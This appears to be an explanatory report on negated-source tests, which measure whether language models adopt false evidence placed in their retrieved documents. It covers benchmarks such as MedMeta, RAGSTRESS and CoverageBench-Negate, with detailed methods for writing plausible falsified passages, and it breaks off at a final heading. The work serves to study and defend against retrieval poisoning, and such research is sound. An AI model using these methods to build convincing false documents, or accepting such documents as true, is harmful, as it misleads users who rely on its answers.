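# Negated-source tests: whether language models reject false evidence placed in their context

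## What a negated-source test is

A negated-source test checks how a language model responds to false evidence. A tester takes documents relevant to a question, reverses or corrupts the facts in them, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model may repeat the false claim, give the answer it would have given without them, or question the documents. The tests matter mostly for systems that search for documents before answering, because the documents they find may be false.

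### Answering from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and places them in a model's context, and the model answers from them. The context is all the text the model receives when it answers, including the instructions, question and documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and described a system with two parts, a retriever and a generator.

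The retriever converts a question into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists it holds for 21 million passages of Wikipedia, each 100 words long. It picks out the few passages that match best, five or ten in their training runs. The generator, which is the language model proper, receives the question with a retrieved passage attached and writes an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

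p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) reflects how well the passage fits the question. Most later systems drop the sum and paste all the passages into one context. Neither method has a term or step that accounts for whether a passage is true.

The model also has parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can answer from training alone. When this knowledge conflicts with the documents, a RAG system should normally follow the documents, because then replacing them updates its answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the matching copy, it got 70 percent of the 2016 leaders and 68 percent of the 2018 leaders right. With the copy from the other date, it got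 12 and 4 percent right, respectively.

The same habit leads models to accept errors in their documents. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model multiple-choice exam questions. It scored 42.3 percent without documents, 98.6 percent with accurate ones and 27 percent with factually corrupted ones. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. The 98.6 percent somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval, because each accurate document was a rewrite of an exam item that included the correct answer. The drop from 42.3 to 27 percent means that on at least 15 percent of the questions, the model answered correctly without documents but incorrectly after reading corrupted ones.

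A false document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Unless the model can run a search, it has only these two sources to draw on. Yang and colleagues write the answer as a function of both, and they present that function as a description of behaviour. A test of this kind records which source the answer followed, but not how the model came to follow it.

### The terms, with one example

A negated source is a document edited so that it contradicts the original. For example, an editor might take a passage containing the sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and replace Ottawa with Toronto throughout. Toronto is then the foil, the specific wrong answer that the edited document supports.

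Before showing the passage, the tester asks the model for the capital of Canada with no documents in the context. The reply, "Ottawa", is the model's closed-book answer. The tester then asks again with the edited passage in the context. Adoption means that the model now gives Toronto as its own answer.

The misleading rate turns this into a number. Suppose a tester has 100 such questions and the model gets 80 of them right closed-book. After reading the edited passages it switches to the foil on 20 of those 80. The misleading rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, and the 20 questions the model never got right drop out of the calculation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, use this definition, with the proviso that an answer containing both the foil and the true answer does not count as misled. (Their benchmark and *RAGSTRESS* are separate works from the same month, and easy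 to confuse.)

Many of these tests use oracle retrieval, which means the tester gives the model exactly the relevant documents, with no search, so that search errors can't affect the results. Relevant documents can still be false. For example, *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) reversed the findings in the abstracts that a set of medical reviews had drawn on.

Context faithfulness means answering according to the supplied documents, whether or not they are true. The model that answers "Toronto" is faithful to its context. Many evaluations of RAG systems reward this property, so when a paper reports high faithfulness, it is worth checking whether anyone also checked that the documents were true.

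### Four possible responses

A model that learned in training that Canada's capital is Ottawa may be given a passage that names Toronto instead. It can adopt the foil and answer "Toronto", keep its closed-book answer of "Ottawa", report the conflict (for instance, by pointing out that the passage names Toronto although the capital is Ottawa), or decline to answer.

These outcomes can overlap. A model may report the conflict and still give either city as its final answer, so a scorer has to decide which part counts. A bare "Ottawa" is ambiguous in a different way, because the model could have evaluated the passage and discounted it, or ignored it altogether. Only a report of the conflict gives direct evidence that the model detected it.

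Some answers fit none of the four. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) gave a model a passage edited to say that the Spanish name "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", and asked what the name means. The original answer was "The Crazy Chicken", but the model answered "the oiled bird". It didn't give the foil, but its answer shouldn't count as robustness either. Longpre and colleagues put such answers in a separate category. A test that only checks whether the foil appeared will miss them.

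### Two meanings of "negated document"

This report covers negated documents whose facts have been reversed without any notice of the change. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), a large recent example, starts from 3,496 short factual claims and adds a contradicting claim for each, about the same topic, entities and event. It then pairs supporting documents with 63,372 edited versions.

Other researchers use the phrase for a document that keeps a false claim intact and adds a warning that it is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) wrote documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with notices before and after the story saying it was fabricated. Further training on documents like these, for six invented claims, raised the rate at which a model endorsed the claims from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. When the same documents were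 only placed in the model's context, the rate was 15.3 percent. The 88.6 percent figure does not estimate how often a model adopts an unlabelled falsehood from its context, because these falsehoods were labelled and training put them into the model's parametric knowledge.

Even among documents with reversed facts, "negated" can mean two things. An editor can write that Ottawa is not the capital of Canada, or that Toronto is. The first edit gives the model no specific false answer to adopt, so the misleading rate defined above does not apply to it.

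### Where the tests come from

These tests began with entity substitution, which means swapping one name for another. In an example from Longpre and colleagues, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. They wanted the model to answer "Taiwan" because they were worried about models that ignored the passage. One model trained on news questions gave its memorised answer up to 75 percent of the time. Two 2023 benchmarks reversed the scoring and counted the true answer as correct. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, and *RECALL* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark built from historical events and scientific terms. In later tests, Yang and colleagues vary the type and severity of the corruption, Zhou and colleagues vary the instructions and the position of the false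 claim in the passage, and Ha and colleagues ask for a conclusion drawn from many studies instead of a single fact.

The change in scoring matters when comparing results across these years, because a model that answers "Taiwan" succeeds by the 2021 standard and fails by the 2023 one. Both standards are reasonable, since a system for looking up this year's office-holders needs the 2021 standard and a system that reads the open web needs at least some of the 2023 one.

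### What to ask of any such test

Interpreting a negated-source test requires checking whether the model already knew the correct answer. Liu and colleagues argue that a model cannot, even in theory, detect a false claim without knowing the corresponding fact. This is nearly right, though a model could also notice that a passage contradicts itself. Chen and colleagues found that most of their six models could not answer the test questions without documents, so they reported results only for models that got more than 70 percent right. That left ChatGPT in English and Chinese, and one other model in Chinese only. ChatGPT answered 89 percent of the English questions correctly without documents and 9 percent with false ones. Because of the filter, ignorance cannot account for most of that drop.

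Even when a model knows the fact, the text may give it little reason for suspicion, so it also matters whether the model could have noticed the error. When Liu and colleagues edited the part of a passage containing the answer, their four models had misleading rates of 81 to 85 percent on historical events and 56 to 69 percent on scientific terms. They suggest that their edits to the science passages mostly introduced logical errors that clashed with the surrounding text, while changing a name or date in a history passage left the rest coherent. This is plausible, but the two sets also differ in subject matter and in how the questions were produced, so the comparison does not show that coherence caused the difference.

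Tests also differ in whether the model can object to the evidence. Liu and colleagues offered only the true answer and the foil for each question, so a model could not report a conflict or decline to answer. Chen and colleagues warned the model that the documents might contain errors and told it exactly what sentence to write if they did. They concede that RAG is not meant for spotting errors, since it assumes a model that lacks the knowledge and needs the documents. Instructions can also lead a model to accept false evidence. In one case from Zhou and colleagues, a model given the same edited passage kept the correct answer, the game *Tomb Raider*, when the prompt let it rely on prior knowledge, but switched to the foil, *Uncharted*, when the prompt made the documents the primary authority. A figure measured under only one of these prompts would be a poor guide to how the model behaves under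 the other.

Chen and colleagues scored objections in two ways. They searched the answers for their prescribed sentence, and they also had ChatGPT judge whether an answer identified an error in other words. ChatGPT was also tested itself, and on the English questions with false documents the two methods roughly agreed on how often it flagged errors, with the search giving 8 percent and the judge 7 percent. It then gave the right answer in 57 percent of the cases it had flagged, but with 100 English questions, this is probably only four answers out of seven. The scoring method made far more difference in a related test, where the documents held no answer and the model was supposed to decline. For ChatGPT's answers in Chinese, the search put the rate of declining at 5 percent and the judge put it at 43 percent.

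## A worked case: reversed abstracts in the MedMeta benchmark

MedMeta tests whether a language model can write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies on one question. Ha and colleagues published it in May 2026. They call it the first benchmark of its kind, although *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* describes a similar one that pairs findings from 100 systematic reviews with the studies behind them. Most of MedMeta uses true evidence, but one condition reverses the findings of every source study. The conclusions that seven models wrote from the reversed findings scored far below those they wrote from the true ones.

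Ha and colleagues take the drop in scores as evidence that current models cannot reject misinformation. The drop is large and clear, but whether it supports that conclusion depends mostly on details in the appendices, such as what the prompt allowed the models to say.

### Choosing the 81 meta-analyses

Ha and colleagues started with 14.2 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and kept the 2.2 million from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 82,233 were meta-analyses or systematic reviews with full text available. The team then kept the 4,740 that had a structured summary of their primary studies, a PubMed abstract for every one of those studies, and a main conclusion explicit enough for a program to extract. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 sorted these papers into medical specialties, which reduced the set to 1,463.

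The next filter matters most for the false-evidence condition. The tested models would see only abstracts, so Gemini Flash 2.5 rated, on a scale of 0 to 5, whether a reader could reasonably reach each published conclusion from the abstracts alone. It rated each paper three times, and 187 papers averaged above 4. The final 81 papers are a sample of these, balanced by publication year. They cover 24 specialties and draw on 2,250 primary studies. The median meta-analysis has 11 abstracts, but a few very large ones raise the average to about 28.

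This filter favours meta-analyses whose abstracts point clearly to one conclusion. Reversing those abstracts should make them point about as clearly to the opposite conclusion, which gives a model less reason to hesitate than conflicting sources would. Gemini Flash 2.5 was also one of the seven models tested, so it was tested on papers it had already judged feasible. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with a model risks bias, but argue that the consistent results across model families make serious distortion unlikely.

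### The conditions and the scale

Each model wrote conclusions under six conditions. In the simplest, it saw only the title of the meta-analysis. In a second closed-book condition, the model broke the title into research questions, answered them from its own knowledge and drafted a conclusion from its answers. If an evaluating model found the draft inadequate, the process continued with new questions. Two other conditions used a search that returned 5 or 10 documents per query from a collection of 25,000 mostly irrelevant abstracts.

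The last two conditions used oracle retrieval. In Golden-RAG, the model received the title and the true abstracts of all the primary studies. Negated-RAG was the same, except that a language model had first reversed the factual claims in the abstracts. No condition combined reversed abstracts with a real search.

Three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, O4 Mini and Qwen3 235B) compared each generated conclusion with the published one, and Ha and colleagues averaged their scores. The rubric runs from 0 to 5:

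- 5: equivalent on all criteria
- 4: the main findings and most of the specifics
- 3: the main findings, with details missing
- 2: some related elements, but a misrepresented core
- 1: substantially different
- 0: contradictory

The criteria include the main finding, numerical results, caveats, safety and implications for future research, so a conclusion can lose points without being wrong.

### The scores

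These are the mean scores for the two closed-book conditions and the two oracle conditions.

| Model | Title only | Closed-book with sub-questions | True abstracts | Reversed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 1.60 | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.70 | 2.27 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
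| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged 3.16 with true abstracts, which roughly corresponds on the rubric to getting the main finding right but missing details. With reversed abstracts it averaged 1.01, a fall of 2.15 points. If the model had ignored the reversed abstracts and answered from training, it should have scored about 2.10, as it did when given only the title. It scored 1.09 points below that, so the reversed abstracts must have changed what it wrote.

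The other models show much the same pattern. Scores ranged from 2.55 to 3.16 with true abstracts, from 1.30 to 2.10 with the title alone, and from 0.98 to 1.19 with reversed abstracts. Ha and colleagues find the result especially striking for Gemini Flash 2.5 and O4 Mini, whose greater knowledge might have helped them notice the contradiction. All seven models scored near 1 with reversed abstracts, so these two fell furthest below their title-only scores mostly because those scores were higher.

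Ha and colleagues describe the reversed-abstract scores as significantly lower than the title-only scores, but Qwen3 8B-DeepSeek is a partial exception. The 95 percent confidence interval for its reversed-abstract score runs from 0.94 to 1.40, which includes its title-only score of 1.30. The researchers report no intervals for the title-only scores and no significance test for this comparison.

All seven models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

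### A similarity metric that missed the reversal

The conclusions also received a BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then matches words between the two texts by how close their lists are and combines the similarities into one score.

The seven models' BERTScores were between 0.835 and 0.855 with true abstracts and between 0.840 and 0.845 with reversed ones. Five of the seven scored slightly higher with the reversed abstracts. A tester who relied on BERTScore alone would have concluded that reversing the evidence made no difference.

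Researchers already knew of this weakness. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the metric, reports that it gives high similarity to a translation with "Tuesday" where the original has "Monday". Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, review several experiments in which BERTScore and related metrics gave high scores to sentences and their negations. They trained a related metric on negated sentence pairs, which made it much more sensitive to negation. But on a set of machine translations with deliberate errors, the retrained metric was much less sensitive to antonyms than to negations. That would limit its use here, since a medical finding may be reversed by changing "lower" to "higher".

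Insensitivity to negation is probably not the whole explanation, because BERTScore hardly separated any of the conditions. The closed-book conclusions written with sub-questions scored between 0.830 and 0.850, although the judges rated some models' closed-book conclusions as much as 0.8 points below those from true abstracts. Raw BERTScores fall in a very narrow range. The software's PyPI page, *BERTScore*, says that good and bad examples get very similar scores when the underlying model is RoBERTa, which is the default for English. In a GitHub discussion opened by dzf0023 (2023), *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore*, one of the software's maintainers put the score for two random sentences at about 0.83.

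Ha and colleagues do not say which underlying model they used. If it was the default, the scores they describe as high are close to what unrelated sentences would get. The software can rescale a raw score x against a baseline b:

rescaled score = (x − b) / (1 − b)

With b at 0.83, Gemini Flash 2.5's scores of 0.855 and 0.845 become about 0.15 and 0.09. The gap is easier to see, but the standard errors grow by the same factor, from about 0.01 to about 0.07, so rescaling would not have revealed a reliable difference. Ha and colleagues are right to reject BERTScore for this purpose, but their explanation, that the false conclusions overlap heavily with the true ones, may well be wrong.

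### Obedience to the prompt

According to Ha and colleagues, current models act as "obedient synthesizers rather than critical reasoners" and cannot reject misinformation, either by using internal knowledge or by noticing logical inconsistencies. The description "obedient synthesizers" is more literally true than they seem to intend.

The prompt for writing the final conclusion, given in an appendix, requires the model to work strictly from the provided context and identify the central affirmative findings. It also includes the line "Do not introduce external knowledge or comment on the completeness of the provided context." The closed-book and retrieval workflows both used this prompt, and Negated-RAG followed the Golden-RAG setup. So even if a model recognised the reversed findings as false, the prompt instructed it not to use that knowledge.

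The prompt gives models a limited opportunity to flag problems with the evidence, since it calls for essential caveats tied to the main finding and does not forbid noting that two abstracts disagree. But it also calls for one concise statement and does not mention that the evidence might be wrong. None of the six conditions included an instruction to assess whether the abstracts were sound.

The Negated-RAG scores therefore measure context faithfulness when the instructions demand it. A model that trusted its own memory over 11 agreeing abstracts would have disobeyed the prompt, and in ordinary evidence synthesis that choice would usually be wrong. To show that models *lack the capability* to reject false evidence, the test would need at least one condition that left them free to object. The instruction could easily have mattered, since changing the prompt was enough to change the answer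 in the *Tomb Raider* case from Zhou and colleagues.

### What the reversed text looked like

The main text describes Negated-RAG as a test of whether models can reject "clearly faulty evidence". But the editing prompt in the appendix requires a version that stays scientifically credible, preserves the study design and the description of the methods, and reaches a contrary result that is "medically plausible and realistic". If the editing model did this well, most of the abstracts would have contained no visible fault, and a reader could have objected to them only by already knowing the true result.

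Comparing the abstracts with one another would not have helped much either, because all of them were reversed together. A set of 11 studies that agree looks like a well-replicated finding. Ha and colleagues call the input "factually inverted and contradictory", but it mainly contradicted the original literature, which was not in the models' context. There may have been some inconsistencies within the sets, because a finding of no difference between two treatments can be reversed in favor of either one, and separate edits might have gone in different directions. How often this happened is unknown.

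It is also unclear what text the editing model received. According to the main text, it reversed the claims in the source abstracts. But the appendix introduces the prompt as a way to negate facts in "the original meta-analysis conclusion", while the prompt's instructions refer to a title and abstract, and its input is labeled "Original Conclusion". Ha and colleagues probably wrote the template for a different kind of text and then ran it on each abstract. If they ran it on the published conclusions instead, the models may have received a ready-made false conclusion to paraphrase, which is much easier than drawing one from a set of false studies. The code they promise to release should show which text they used.

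The MedMeta paper does not name the editing model or describe any check that its edits reversed the findings. An edit that left part of the original result intact would have raised the score of a model that followed its documents perfectly.

### How much the models already knew

A model needs some knowledge of the true finding to reject a plausible false one, and MedMeta was designed to limit that knowledge. Ha and colleagues wanted models to synthesise evidence instead of reciting memorised conclusions, so they restricted the publication dates, included papers from after the models' training, and aimed for studies that were "not overly well-known". These choices are sensible for a test of synthesis, but they make it hard for models to recognise false evidence.

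The title-only scores suggest that they largely succeeded. A score of 2 means a conclusion misrepresents the core of the original, and only Gemini Flash 2.5 averaged above 2 from the title alone. These are averages, so a model may have known some answers well and others not at all.

The best evidence for the paper's interpretation is Gemini Flash 2.5's other closed-book score. When the model worked through sub-questions without any documents, it averaged 2.90, only 0.26 below its score with the true abstracts. This suggests that it had a good deal of relevant knowledge, so ignorance does not explain very well why the conclusions it wrote from the reversed abstracts scored 1.01.

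There are two reasons for caution. When a model writes a single statement from documents, it may not use knowledge that it shows when given a series of research questions and a round of revision. Some of the 2.90 may also reflect generic material, such as caveats and calls for further trials, which the rubric credits and a model can supply without knowing what the studies found. For Gemma 27B, which scored only 1.77 with sub-questions, lack of knowledge is still an adequate explanation.

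The misleading rate would have helped here, because it leaves out questions a model could not answer closed-book. Ha and colleagues had closed-book conclusions from every model and could have restricted the comparison to the meta-analyses each model got right, but they report only averages over the full set.

### Who checked the judges

Because the scores come from language models, Ha and colleagues compared them with human ratings. They recruited nine annotators (three pharmacists, two biologists and four people with a master's-level background in biohealth), averaging between one and a half and two years of experience. For 20 of the 81 meta-analyses, three annotators scored each conclusion. The correlation between human and model scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, and the abstract gives the higher figure.

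The comparison covered two models, Gemma 27B and MedGemma 27B, and two conditions, true abstracts and closed-book answers with sub-questions. None of the conclusions came from Negated-RAG, so the validation provides little evidence of how well judges and humans agree on the lowest scores, which may depend on how a judge treats a contradiction or a refusal.

Individual scores were fairly noisy even for the conclusions that the human annotators did check. For MedGemma 27B with true abstracts, the 95 percent limits of agreement ran from 1.18 points below the model judges' score to 1.46 above it. Much of this noise should average out over 81 meta-analyses, and human annotators are very unlikely to have given reversed conclusions an average near 3, so the large drop is probably real. The validation gives less support to finer distinctions, such as the difference between O4 Mini's 1.19 and Gemini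 Flash 2.5's 1.01. O4 Mini was also one of the three judges, so it supplied a third of its own score.

### What a score near 1 can hide

The judges saw only the generated conclusion and the published one, not the abstracts, so they could not tell whether a model had followed false evidence or objected to it.

Suppose a published meta-analysis found that a drug lowers mortality, and the abstracts are reversed to report that it raises mortality. An answer that adopts the reversed finding contradicts the original and should score 0, or perhaps 1 if a judge gives some credit for the right drug and outcome. An answer that declines to draw a conclusion because the abstracts look unreliable makes no claim about mortality, so it is "substantially different" from the original and should score about 1. (The lowest label on the human annotators' version of the scale was "No Similarity", so a refusal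 would score 0 there.) A model that adopted every false finding and a model that refused every time could both average about 1.

The rubric also gives no credit for reporting a conflict. A model that wrote that the abstracts contradicted established evidence, then gave the reversed finding anyway, would score no better than one that gave the finding without comment. A model could score high only by stating something close to the original conclusion, which the prompt told it not to take from memory.

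An average near 1 is in fact a little high for pure adoption, since the rubric reserves 0 for contradictions. The judges may have been generous, the edits may have been incomplete, or some of the conclusions may have kept the true finding. The confidence intervals allow a rough limit on the last possibility. Gemini Flash 2.5's interval was 1.01 plus or minus 0.19. If it describes variation across the 81 meta-analyses and was calculated in the usual way, the standard deviation of the scores is

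0.19 × √81 / 1.96 ≈ 0.87

The lowest score that requires the right main findings is 3, which is 1.99 points above the average. A standard result in statistics, Cantelli's inequality, limits the share of scores that can lie this far above the average:

0.87² / (0.87² + 1.99²) ≈ 0.16

So Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 3 or more on at most 13 of the 81 meta-analyses, or about 16 percent. For O4 Mini, which had a higher average and a wider interval, the same calculation gives a limit of about 27 percent. The true shares could be zero. These limits support the claim that models seldom recovered the true conclusion from reversed abstracts, but they do not rule out that O4 Mini did so fairly often.

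Ha and colleagues word this finding differently across the paper. In the abstract, they write that "all tested models fail" to identify and reject incorrect evidence. In the introduction, models "often fail" to do so, and in the conclusion they "universally fail". "All" is accurate for the average scores, since they fell for all seven models. For individual conclusions, "often" is safer, because a mean quality score doesn't show how many times a model adopted the false evidence.

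Such a count would not be hard to produce, since seven models and 81 meta-analyses make 567 conclusions, few enough for two people to read and sort into adoptions, retained true findings, reported conflicts and refusals. Ha and colleagues state that every model turned the false claims into a coherent but false conclusion, and given the prompt, this probably happened in most cases.

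## Writing the false documents and checking them

A language model wrote MedMeta's reversed abstracts, and Ha and colleagues describe no check on them. A bad edit distorts the score in a way that looks like model behaviour. A model appears to resist false evidence if it repeats a true claim that was left in the document, and it appears gullible if it accepts both the old claim and a new one that is compatible with it.

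### Six kinds of edit

The table applies six common edits to one invented sentence: "In a trial in Ottawa, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 points."

| Edit | Result | What it tests | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed finding | "...the drug raised blood pressure..." | Whether the model adopts the opposite conclusion | Other sentences still support the original, or both findings can hold |
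| Entity swap | "In a trial in Toronto..." | Whether the model gives up a name it knows | Nearby details still fit the old name |
| Changed number | "...by 2 points" | Whether the model copies a wrong value | The passage has no number that matters to the question |
| Inserted negation | "...the drug did not lower blood pressure..." | Whether the model drops a claim | There is no foil to adopt, and the sentence may read oddly |
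| Added contradiction | The original, then "In fact, the drug raised blood pressure" | How the model chooses between two statements in one document | The true answer is still there to copy |
| Whole false document | A new article about a trial where blood pressure rose | Whether the model believes a coherent false account | The writer invents details that blur the conflict |

### Names that no longer fit

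Entity swaps take little work because a program can make them. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) used software to find the names, dates and numbers in a passage. They matched one of these to the answer and replaced every occurrence of it with a random item of the same type from a bank of 76,953. This worked for 56.7 percent of 174,640 questions. Most of the failures were questions whose answer the software did not recognise as a named entity.

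In one of their edited passages, David Soul was "born David Richard Solberg in Amritsar, Illinois". The program replaced every "Chicago" with "Amritsar", so the passage also mentions the Amritsar White Sox. The program doesn't update pronouns, so when it replaces one person with another, the passage still uses the original person's "he" or "she".

Leftover details like these reveal the edit. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced Washington D.C. with London in a sentence about the American capital, so the sentence placed the Washington Monument in London. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." Across their quiz questions, models mostly kept their original answers when the false evidence came from swaps like this, and the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models did so more than the smaller ones. If models rarely adopt swapped names, this may therefore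 show only that they detect clumsy edits.

Simple automatic checks do not catch this. Ju and colleagues sampled 200 edited passages and checked that the new name was present, the old name was gone, the text had changed and its length was reasonable. All 200 passed, but "Amritsar, Illinois" would pass too, and they call the checks necessary but not sufficient. The sample also came from only one of their two source datasets. In an example from the other dataset, the false answer to a question about the rufiyaa is Sri Lanka, but the printed excerpt of the edited passage still describes the rufiyaa as the currency of the Maldives. This may be an error in the table, but if the passage really reads that way, a model that answers "Maldives" is following its document and will wrongly appear to have rejected it.

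Invented subjects avoid most of these clues. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) starts from 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and products, and changes one attribute at a time to make 7,440 conflicting pairs. Some attributes, such as a person's profession, depend on others, so the alternatives had to fit each entity individually. But models have no parametric knowledge of fictional entities, so these pairs can show which source a model prefers but not whether it rejects a falsehood.

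A tester needs a control, such as a harmless edit, to tell how many changed answers come from the false claim and how many from editing the text. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with another name for the same thing, which creates no conflict, and their 2021 model still gave a third answer at least 15 percent of the time. Current models are probably steadier.

### Edits that never happened

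A program that falsifies passages by rule fails when a passage contains nothing the rule can change. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) applied three rules to passages from a fact-checking dataset, which swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations, and logged every edit. When the test required all three retrieved passages to be false, the number rule achieved this in 6 percent of cases, the name rule in 29 percent and the negation rule in 37 percent. Most of the sentences had no number to change. When the test required only one false passage, the number rule produced one in 41 percent of cases, and in the rest the model read only true text.

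Without the log, those cases would have counted as resistance. An earlier version of the study also had a broken baseline. It converted the requested share of false passages, p, into a number of passages, m, with the formula

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

This never gives zero, so the "clean" condition contained a corrupted passage. Fasolino withdrew that baseline and a ranking of the three rules by strength.

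One difference between the rules held up. The model repeated a swapped name or number in 15.2 percent of runs and an inserted negation in 1.1 percent. The second figure is a lower bound, because the scoring looked for an explicit cue such as "never". It is also low partly because a document saying that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President" gives the model no other name to repeat. People rarely write such sentences except to deny a rumour, so the wording may also have made the model less likely to accept the claim, though the study did not test that. All of these rates are rough, because they come from one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions.

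### Whole false passages

In their other method, Xie and colleagues picked a wrong answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch. Models adopted the answers in these passages far more readily. When given two such passages and no true evidence, ChatGPT kept its original answer in only 3.7 percent of the quiz questions where it chose either that answer or the false one. GPT-4 did so in 8.9 percent.

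Xie and colleagues attribute the persuasiveness of the generated passages to their coherence, which probably explains much of it. But these passages also differ from swapped ones in other ways. The passage naming Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cites an official government website and adds a royal palace. In another of their experiments, ChatGPT tended to side with whichever evidence was longer. Whole false passages persuade better than swapped names, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

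A model that is free to invent details can also write a passage that doesn't contradict the fact it was meant to contradict. Xie and colleagues print an example from their finished dataset. Antonio Vivaldi composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, which premiered in 1714. ChatGPT's false passage credits the video-game composer Yasunori Mitsuda, who supposedly wrote music for a production that premiered in Milan in 2019. A reader could accept both claims, since a new production can have new music.

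It got there even though a second model checked every passage for entailment, meaning whether the text supports the answer it was written for. That model was right on 99 percent of 200 hand-checked examples, and the check removed about half of the remaining quiz items for Vicuna-33B, one of the tested models. But a passage can support the foil, and so pass the check, without ruling out the true answer.

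Flawed test items can make a model appear more resistant to false evidence than it is. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a false passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, the question strongly hinted at its answer, or the fact was common sense that no passage could plausibly overturn.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) controls more tightly for length and style. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer, all of similar length and in the same news style. A program checked that each false passage contained the foil and not the true answer, but Lai and Huang point out that a passage can contain an answer without supporting it, or imply one without naming it. Gemini also graded the models' answers. Lai and Huang released 100 items for review, but no human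 adjudicated the passages or the grades.

Other teams had people check the items. Reviewers for *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared each question with its documents and rejected items that mixed up two entities, lacked support for an answer or gave the answer away. In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026), one false fact has to hold across tables, text and a graph of linked facts. Researchers checked by hand that the replacements agreed with one another and that the new answer followed from them.

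### Rewriting one sentence: CoverageBench-Negate

A tester can also keep a real document and rewrite only the sentence that carries the claim. *Coverage Under Contradiction* describes the most detailed procedure of this kind, which Abrishamchian and colleagues used to build a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate. They started with 116,842 links, each joining a short claim to a document that supports it. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, then did the following:

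1. **Negate the claim.** The model writes a version that cannot be true together with the original, keeping the same topic, entities and event. It then checks that the new claim reverses the meaning and reads naturally, and tries again up to three times if both claims could be true.
2. **Find the supporting span.** The model quotes the exact words in the document that support the original claim. If it finds none, the link drops out.
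3. **Rewrite only that span.** Everything else in the document stays as it was.
4. **Validate.** A program confirms that the old span is gone, that the length is acceptable and that no wording betrays an artificial edit. The model then judges whether the document has stopped supporting the old claim, now supports the new one and keeps its context. A failed edit gets one more attempt.

In their example, the negated claim is "WBC count often remains elevated even after the infection has cleared" (WBC stands for white blood cell). A sentence in the source document ends "the child's WBC count will return to normal." After the rewrite, the child's count "often remains elevated". The new sentence reads naturally without the word "not".

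The model also sorts the negated claims into six types. Some deny that an event happened or that two things are related, others reverse an outcome, a quantity or a direction, and the rest replace a word with its opposite. These labels let a tester check whether a model resists one type of change better than another.

Of the 116,842 links, 63,372 (54.2 percent) produced a usable pair of original and edited documents. Another 35.9 percent dropped out because the model could find no supporting span in the document, 5.7 percent because the negated claim collided with another claim on the same topic, and 4.2 percent because the edit was empty or failed validation. Some of the documents without a supporting span probably support their claim indirectly, over several sentences. The finished benchmark therefore leans towards documents with one quotable sentence, which are also the easiest to falsify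 cleanly. Abrishamchian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the retained links differ from the rest.

### What human readers made of the edits

Llama had approved its own work, so the team used a second model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge all 63,372 pairs. Gemma confirmed all three document criteria for 78 percent of them. The judgments are public, so users can exclude the roughly 14,000 pairs with at least one disputed criterion.

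Two people then rated 120 pairs that Llama had approved. They judged that the claims contradicted each other in 90 and 78 percent of pairs, and that the context was intact in 86 and 91 percent. They disagreed much more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One said it had in 88 percent of pairs, and the other in only 58 percent. By the stricter rater's standard, about two in five edited documents still gave the true claim some support, which can happen when an edit rewrites one sentence but the document makes the same point elsewhere. The sample deliberately included many pairs that had scored poorly on an automatic similarity check, so these figures don't estimate the rates for the whole benchmark.

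The two readers agreed only 64 percent of the time on the criteria about the edits. If that figure applies to this criterion, it is not much better than chance. Two people who say yes 88 and 58 percent of the time at random would agree on

0.88 × 0.58 + 0.12 × 0.42 ≈ 0.56

or 56 percent of pairs. A tester who wants human validation should probably give annotators a definition of "supports" with worked examples before trusting their percentages.

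### Whether both claims can be true

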